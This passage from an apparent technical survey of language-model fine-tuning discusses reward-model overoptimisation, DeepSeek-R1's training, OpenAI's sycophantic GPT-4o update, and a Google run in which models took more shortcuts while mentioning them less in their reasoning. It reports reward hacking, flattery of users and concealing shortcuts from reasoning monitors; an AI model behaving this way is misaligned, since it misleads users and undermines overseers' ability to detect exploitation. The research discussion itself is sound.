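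Evolution strategies need no backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight affects the output, so the program only has to generate text and score it. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, without first reducing the number of weights to search over. Most researchers had assumed that it could not work for large models, because a random change to billions of weights is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction that improves the reward. The result shows that raising a reward does not require differentiating the policy, even at that size. But evolution strategies still score text that the latest versions of the model have just written, as RLOO, GRPO and online DPO do.

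### Fresh answers or the policy gradient

Training on fresh answers accounts for most of the measured difference. With the loss held fixed, replacing old answers with fresh ones improved the policy in dialogue, summarisation and mathematics. When researchers kept the answers fresh and replaced a policy gradient with the DPO loss, the results were about equal or depended on the test. PPO's lead over DPO in the earlier comparisons therefore probably came largely from PPO being online. The main exception is the programming results, which involved a verifiable reward.

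Online DPO loses most of offline DPO's practical advantage because it needs a reward model or a verifier and has to generate text during training. It still avoids a critic, but so do RLOO and GRPO. A developer who has the resources to generate and score new answers can therefore choose between these methods based on stability and convenience. A developer who doesn't will usually gain more from better comparisons, ideally between answers that the model itself would write, than from a different offline loss.

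## Experiments that measure exploitation of the learned reward

PPO, GRPO and online DPO can all train against a reward model's scores, so all of them can exploit its errors. The damage is hard to measure because text rarely has a true score, and collecting enough human ratings to track a whole training run is expensive. Researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of human raters.

### A reward model in place of people

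In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against one proxy at a time and recorded its gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

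They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, usually without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of N. The kept answers form a new distribution, and the formula given earlier for its KL divergence from the original follows from a short calculation. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the original policy's answers. The system keeps it only if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, so its probability changes by a factor of N × u^(N−1). If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of this factor over the kept answers gives

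KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original policy is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for N = 60,000. Best-of-N therefore stays close to the original policy even with tens of thousands of samples.

### Where the gold score peaks

Under both methods, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

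best-of-N: gold = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold = d × (a − b × log d)

The gold score is zero for the starting policy, and its unit is one standard deviation. The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means that exploitation reduces the gain sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula is unreliable very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

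The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / (2b), where the gold score is a² / (4b). The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d. The table uses illustrative values, not fitted ones, with a = 1 for best-of-N, a = 0.6 for PPO, and b = 0.2 for both.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
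| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.40 |

With these values, best-of-N peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. PPO has to move much further to reach its peak, but the peak is higher. Gao and colleagues found both differences in their experiments. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores looked much more alike.

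Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and small changes in b have a large effect under PPO. In the example, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86 and moves it from a KL divergence of 55 to one of 106.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10 and a 12-million-parameter proxy, the system kept the answer "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100, it kept a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, and at N = 30,000 the system kept an answer about potholes whose gold score was slightly higher than the sponge answer's.

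### Why more optimisation makes answers worse

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The expected gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

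The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy leaves the range of the training comparisons. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep writing more after extra length has stopped helping.

Training the proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced exploitation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so in this limited test the larger policy did not exploit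 the proxy sooner.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

The gold model never gives conflicting judgements, as a group of people can, and it belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies. The proxies may therefore learn its judgements more easily than people's, and may share its errors. So a developer can't use the curves to determine the KL divergence at which human approval would peak.

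The experiment also measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues note that their design can't detect a second gap, between the answers human judges choose and what people actually want. A person may prefer an answer that merely looks right. Wen and colleagues found that PPO raised human approval while the share of correct answers barely changed. A gold model trained to reproduce those approvals would have scored the change as an improvement.

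### The KL penalty as a way of stopping early

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty of varying strength to PPO. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the divergence stop growing sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

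Later theory helps explain why a penalty might do no more than this. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers a pass-or-fail reward that accepts some wrong answers. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 8% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 2% of the time, and an answer that fails 90% of the time. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so correct answers remain four times as common as wrong answers that pass, whatever the penalty coefficient β.

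| Policy | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 18.6% | 4.6% | 76.8% |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 75.4% | 18.9% | 5.7% |

A stronger penalty reduces exploits and correct answers in the same proportion. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that a tight limit on the KL divergence keeps exploits rare only if they were already rare in the reference model. In a real network, prompts share weights, so training can also change the ratio of exploits to correct answers.

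The image experiments with Flow-GRPO are a partial counterexample. The KL penalty preserved image quality at the same accuracy, which seems to be more than early stopping would achieve. However, the reward ignored image quality, the reference model already produced good images, and the experiments did not compare the runs at equal KL divergence.

### When the penalty can fail completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail to restrain a policy at all if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on the *tail* of the reward distribution, meaning the probability that an answer from the reference model scores above some high value t. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability falls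 more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose a new policy gives answers with rewards above t a total probability of 10 / t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least 10, because it gets an extra reward of about t or more with a probability of 10 / t. The KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were to begin with:

| t | New probability of a reward above t | KL if the tail is 1 / t³ (heavy) | KL if the tail is e^(−t) (light) |
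|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward with almost no KL penalty by choosing ever more extreme answers ever less often. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy is no more useful than the reference, because it behaves differently only once in 100,000 answers. With a light tail, the extra reward always requires a KL divergence of about 10.

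Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty improves the optimal policy without limit if the error and the true quality both have light tails, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so strong optimisation brings no improvement over the average answer.

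To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two public ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards also found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13. They conclude that heavy tails probably don't explain the fall in Gao's experiments, and suspect that the proxies' errors depended on answer quality. Even with heavy tails, the useless policy is only one of many with a high penalised reward, and training may not find it.

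In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately distorted a small reward model's scores by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves every ranking but makes extreme scores far more extreme. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model's score as the gold score. With the usual KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed.

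Replacing the KL penalty with the *Rényi divergence* prevented the collapse, and the gold score usually rose and levelled off. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of π / π_ref over the policy's answers, so a single very large ratio dominates it. In the second row of the table, the policy has a KL divergence of 0.15 from the heavy-tailed reference, but its Rényi divergence is 11.5. The choice of penalty can therefore matter a great deal when extreme scores are common, but they probably aren't in most cases, since public reward models have light-tailed scores.

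### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related loss that has no further effect once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a fixed margin. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones.

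For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data, so finishing one pass through the comparisons could make the model worse. Gao's formula for PPO fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

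Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate, so neither was a good warning sign. The cause seems to be the coverage problem described earlier, in which many policies fit the comparisons equally well and some of them favour answers that nobody compared. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) add in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when each answer appears in only one comparison, β can slow the move towards such a policy but can't change where training ends up.

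These results weaken one possible argument for DPO. Omitting the reward model saves compute, but the errors then appear in the policy, where a developer can't inspect or correct them separately.

### More comparisons and newer ones

The most direct remedy is a better reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional data helps. They repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling could reach with N up to 8,192.

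This peak grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Intuitively, the best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The same theory suggests that the KL divergence at which to stop should grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of about 2.3.

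The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels, and also when the researchers replaced best-of-N with an approximation of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or use human comparisons.

All of these comparisons were between answers from the original policy. Collecting new ones during training should help more, because they cover the answers that the policy has moved towards. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their PPO curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

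b × d × log k

In the earlier example, four stages would raise the score at d = 7.39 from 1.48 to 3.53. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a and b are the same at every stage and that the distances add. The Atari experiments are better evidence that fresh comparisons work, since new labels removed exploits that remained when the reward model was frozen.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. Its internal activations differed markedly between exploiting and normal answers, so the method feeds information from inside the policy back to the reward model to try to keep the reward model current.

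### Marking down uncertain scores

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. When they disagree about an answer, at least some of them must be wrong, so a cautious developer can lower its reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula for this by imagining an adversary who can shift the odds towards low scores at a cost:

cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

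Suppose five reward models all score one answer 2, while four of them score another answer 4 and the fifth scores it −2. The second answer has the higher average, 2.8, but at β = 1 its cautious reward is −0.40, while the first answer's is still 2.

This works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If all five learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will give a long, empty answer similarly high scores, and the formula will not lower its score. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose study Aouad and colleagues cite, say that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

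Fisch and colleagues applied the idea to offline training. They trained the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two answers matched the difference between a reward model's scores for them. They then extended this to a family of reward models, guarding against the worst case in the family. Their method did better than DPO and IPO when the comparisons were biased, and about the same when they weren't.

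### Correcting for length

Length is the best-known shortcut, but correcting for it does not stop models from exploiting the learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO for their 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. They also found that smaller models' implicit rewards depended more on length, and a weak model may rely on whichever easy feature remains after the correction.

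### Written rubrics and stronger judges

Many developers now replace the single learned score with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. People can read and correct a rubric, but policies exploit this kind of reward too.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models. They counted the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit and how many of those the whole panel rejected.

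| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers, but it also differs from GPT-4o-mini in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning.

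A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Even with the strong judge, evaluators using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while evaluators without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward including certain content, so adding claims raises the score even if some are wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair rubrics before training.

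Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made a fixed rubric harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold judge. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

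| 8-billion-parameter model | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late science score by 7 points, but the score still declined. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5, about 10 points more than the late average with dropout. Early stopping would therefore have helped more than dropout, provided that the developer could tell when to stop. The training reward can't be used to identify that point, because it keeps rising.

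A stronger judge can find the peak by checking only a few hundred answers every so often. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely the same policy would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four of their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can't detect faults in the rubric itself, so a developer still needs people, or judges who don't use the rubric, to check whether the answers are improving.

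## What developers report about deployed models

Companies that train language models face the same exploitation of learned rewards, and some publish technical reports. These reports describe the methods developers chose for their products, but they seldom show how another method would have performed on the same model.

### From PPO to group averages

Meta used PPO only in the later rounds of fine-tuning Llama 2, released in 2023. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety on more than a million human comparisons. The early rounds used only *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and then learns to imitate the one with the highest score. Meta then applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced.

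Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. It had also tried PPO, and reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Meta trained in six rounds rather than on one fixed dataset, using mainly recent comparisons between answers from its best models so far, which kept the data close to what the policy would write. In the controlled comparisons, fresh answers like these accounted for most of the advantage of online methods. Meta also added a supervised loss on the chosen answers, a remedy for likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues also tested.

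Later in 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used both DPO and PPO to train Tülu 3. It first used DPO on comparisons labelled by an AI judge, then PPO with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Model | Training after supervised fine-tuning | Baseline for the policy gradient | Source of the reward or comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
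| Llama 2 (2023) | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Critic | Human comparisons |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Rejection sampling and DPO | – | Human comparisons |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO, then PPO | Critic | AI judge, then programmed checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO | Group average | Programmed checks, with reward models near the end |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | DPO, then a variant of GRPO | Group average | Programmed checks, with an AI judge for open-ended chat |
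| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | GRPO | Group average | Programmed checks, with an AI judge and rubrics for general tasks |

By late 2025, these developers had replaced the critic with the average reward of a group of answers. The Qwen team's GSPO and MiniMax's CISPO change how the update weights or clips tokens, and neither uses a critic. The Allen Institute still used DPO to train its later model, Olmo 3, before applying reinforcement learning.

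Reinforcement learning also takes up a larger share of the training budget than it used to. InstructGPT's PPO run used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, while DeepSeek reported that post-training V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pretraining it. Most of this growth came with rewards that a program can check, so it does not show that developers can now optimise a learned reward for longer.

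### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, describes two models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning, starting from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. R1-Zero had to write its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the required format.

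Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and GRPO computed advantages from the rewards. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%.

Earlier experiments suggested that supervised fine-tuning must come before policy gradient training, because a model learns little from prompts on which all its answers score about the same. R1-Zero could skip that stage because the pretrained model already solved some problems. If its 15.6% success rate applied equally to every question, 93% of 16-answer groups would contain at least one correct answer. Real questions vary in difficulty, so in many groups all the answers would still have received the same score. DeepSeek attributes the pretrained model's ability to the large amount of mathematics and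 code in its pretraining data, which included worked solutions.

DeepSeek chose GRPO over PPO mainly to avoid training a critic. A critic takes up memory, and long reasoning is especially hard for it to evaluate halfway through, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a mathematics test with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source programs. At λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, PPO nearly caught up. The test therefore supports choosing GRPO because it needs less tuning and memory, but gives little reason to expect a better final model.

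### Looser limits than the formula suggests

GRPO includes PPO's clipping and a KL penalty, but DeepSeek relaxed both. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, it set the clipping parameter ε to 10, while PPO usually uses 0.2. This puts the limits on the probability ratio at −9 and 11, and the lower limit has no effect because a ratio can't be negative. Clipping removes the gradient for a token in an above-average answer only after the token has become 11 times as likely.

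DeepSeek reports that a lower clipping limit removed the gradients of many tokens and made the model worse, while a higher one could make training unstable. This agrees with later evidence that ordinary clipping limits how much training can raise the probability of rare tokens. DeepSeek still took 16 gradient steps on each large batch of answers, so some limit on the probability ratio could matter.

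DeepSeek set the KL penalty's coefficient to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's movement without keeping it close to the original model. DeepSeek did this because a policy trained for thousands of steps may need to move far from where it started. Moving that far is safer when a program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them, because a correct answer stays correct however unusual the text around it becomes.

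### Learned rewards for the last 400 steps

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to correct this:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. GRPO on reasoning problems, with programmed rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning solutions sampled from the model of the second stage and filtered for correctness, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
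4. GRPO for 1,700 steps on a mixture of tasks, with reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last 400.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, instead of human raters to compare each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek then averaged the results, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe.

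DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps with these learned rewards because it found that more "may lead to reward hacking", in which the model exploits errors in the reward. It had avoided reward models for reasoning for the same reason, and because retraining them during a long run would take more compute and complicate the process. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), learned rewards were feasible in the fourth stage only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking is enough to explain why it used them so briefly.

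The model's benchmark scores changed as follows over the four stages. AIME and AlpacaEval scores are percentages, and a higher Codeforces rating means better performance in programming contests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
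| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2, which used reinforcement learning on reasoning alone, raised the AIME score by 15 points but had little effect on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Stage 4 raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. General prompts and learned rewards were used only in its last 400 steps, so those steps probably produced much of the gain. However, DeepSeek gives no scores from just before those steps, and the new prompts may have contributed as well as the new rewards.

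The chat scores also make the method look somewhat better than it is. AI models judge both benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using a prompt in ArenaHard's format. The policy therefore learned to produce answers preferred by a judge whose instructions were much like those of the benchmark's judge. Users may also have preferred its answers, but these scores can't establish that.

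### What a program can check

DeepSeek's reasoning data show the range of tasks that verifiable rewards can cover. The data consisted of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, and a further 8,000 bug fixes. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. A written proof has no single final answer to compare with a known one.

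A model can be rewarded for the wrong reason even when its answers can be checked. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time, and when it is, the policy gradient reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. A program is less likely than a multiple-choice answer to pass by luck if the tests are thorough. DeepSeek had no official tests for 7,655 contest problems that it used to prepare examples for supervised fine-tuning, so it had an earlier model write tests. It discarded those that correct programs failed, then selected ones that caught faults in incorrect programs. This filtering addresses a weakness that Wen and colleagues had found, where using two simple tests per problem taught a model to write code that only looked right.

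Testing a change to a large piece of software is a reliable check, but it can take so long that it holds up the whole training run. DeepSeek therefore used little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was little better than DeepSeek-V3 at such tasks. For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek used supervised data and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. It described longer training on these tasks as an open problem.

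### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

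OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o made the model more flattering. GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and introduced more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

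A small change in the weight of one reward can have a large effect. Suppose a candid and a flattering answer receive the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs at half weight | Total with thumbs at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Flattering | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 8% of the time with the thumbs reward at half weight and 99% of the time at full weight. The reward models are the same in both cases, and the main one still scores the candid answer higher.

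OpenAI's tests before release gave mostly good results, but none of the evaluations it required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and users' choices between two answers. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on these measures, so the trial could not reveal that the new reward was part of the problem. Gao and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by judging the policy with a gold score that they never used in training.

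The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when user trials look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some versions early. These changes make exploitation easier to catch but do not remove its cause, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep the thumbs reward. It said the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered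 any use of thumbs-up data risky.

It is unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no training runs that left out one change at a time. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Still, the episode shows that real users' approval can be a poor reward.

### Training on written reasoning at Google

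Exploitation can become harder to detect when training also acts on a model's written reasoning. For Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company analysed an existing small training run to estimate this effect. The run did not contribute to any released model. The measurements concern shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main ones:

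| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model discussed shortcuts less but apparently took more of them. If the 26% increase reflects the true number, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it took silently rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On this reading, the use of telltale words fell much more than the number of openly acknowledged shortcuts.

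A policy gradient can have this effect if answers score worse when their reasoning reveals a shortcut. The update makes all the tokens of such an answer less likely, including the words that revealed the shortcut. A model can avoid the low score by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out those words. If it only leaves out the words, it keeps whatever reward the shortcut earns. Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

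This matters for any developer who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether it is exploiting the reward. When DeepSeek trained R1, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the safety reward model scored the reasoning as well. Scoring the reasoning for safety might remove harmful content from it, or it might teach R1 to leave such content unwritten while still acting on it. Google's run shows that the second outcome is possible, but it concerned shortcuts rather than harmful content, so we can't infer from it how likely that outcome was for R1.

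### How much developers' choices can prove

A developer's choice of method is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. When Meta moved from PPO to DPO, it also had a larger model, new data and a different training process. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, not the 671-billion-parameter one it released. A company may also reasonably drop the critic to save memory, even if keeping it would have made the model slightly better.

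Companies also decide which results to publish. OpenAI explained the thumbs reward after users noticed the flattery, but similar problems that developers caught before release may never become public. Companies describe successful recipes in reports that help promote their models. This selection makes it hard to estimate how often learned rewards fail in practice.

The leading closed developers disclose the least about their algorithms. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's training makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, which is also true of PPO, GRPO and online DPO. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" for multi-step reasoning, which could describe almost any method. Safety reporting has also been thin. In 2025, Fortune reported that the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 had been criticized as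 too short, and that OpenAI would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1.

The evidence on algorithms therefore comes mainly from developers that release their models' weights, and these developers influence one another's choices. Olmo 3's training builds on GRPO and on published corrections to it, so its use of a group average partly reflects DeepSeek's earlier success. When several developers use the same method, one may have tested it and the others may have adopted it because of that result.
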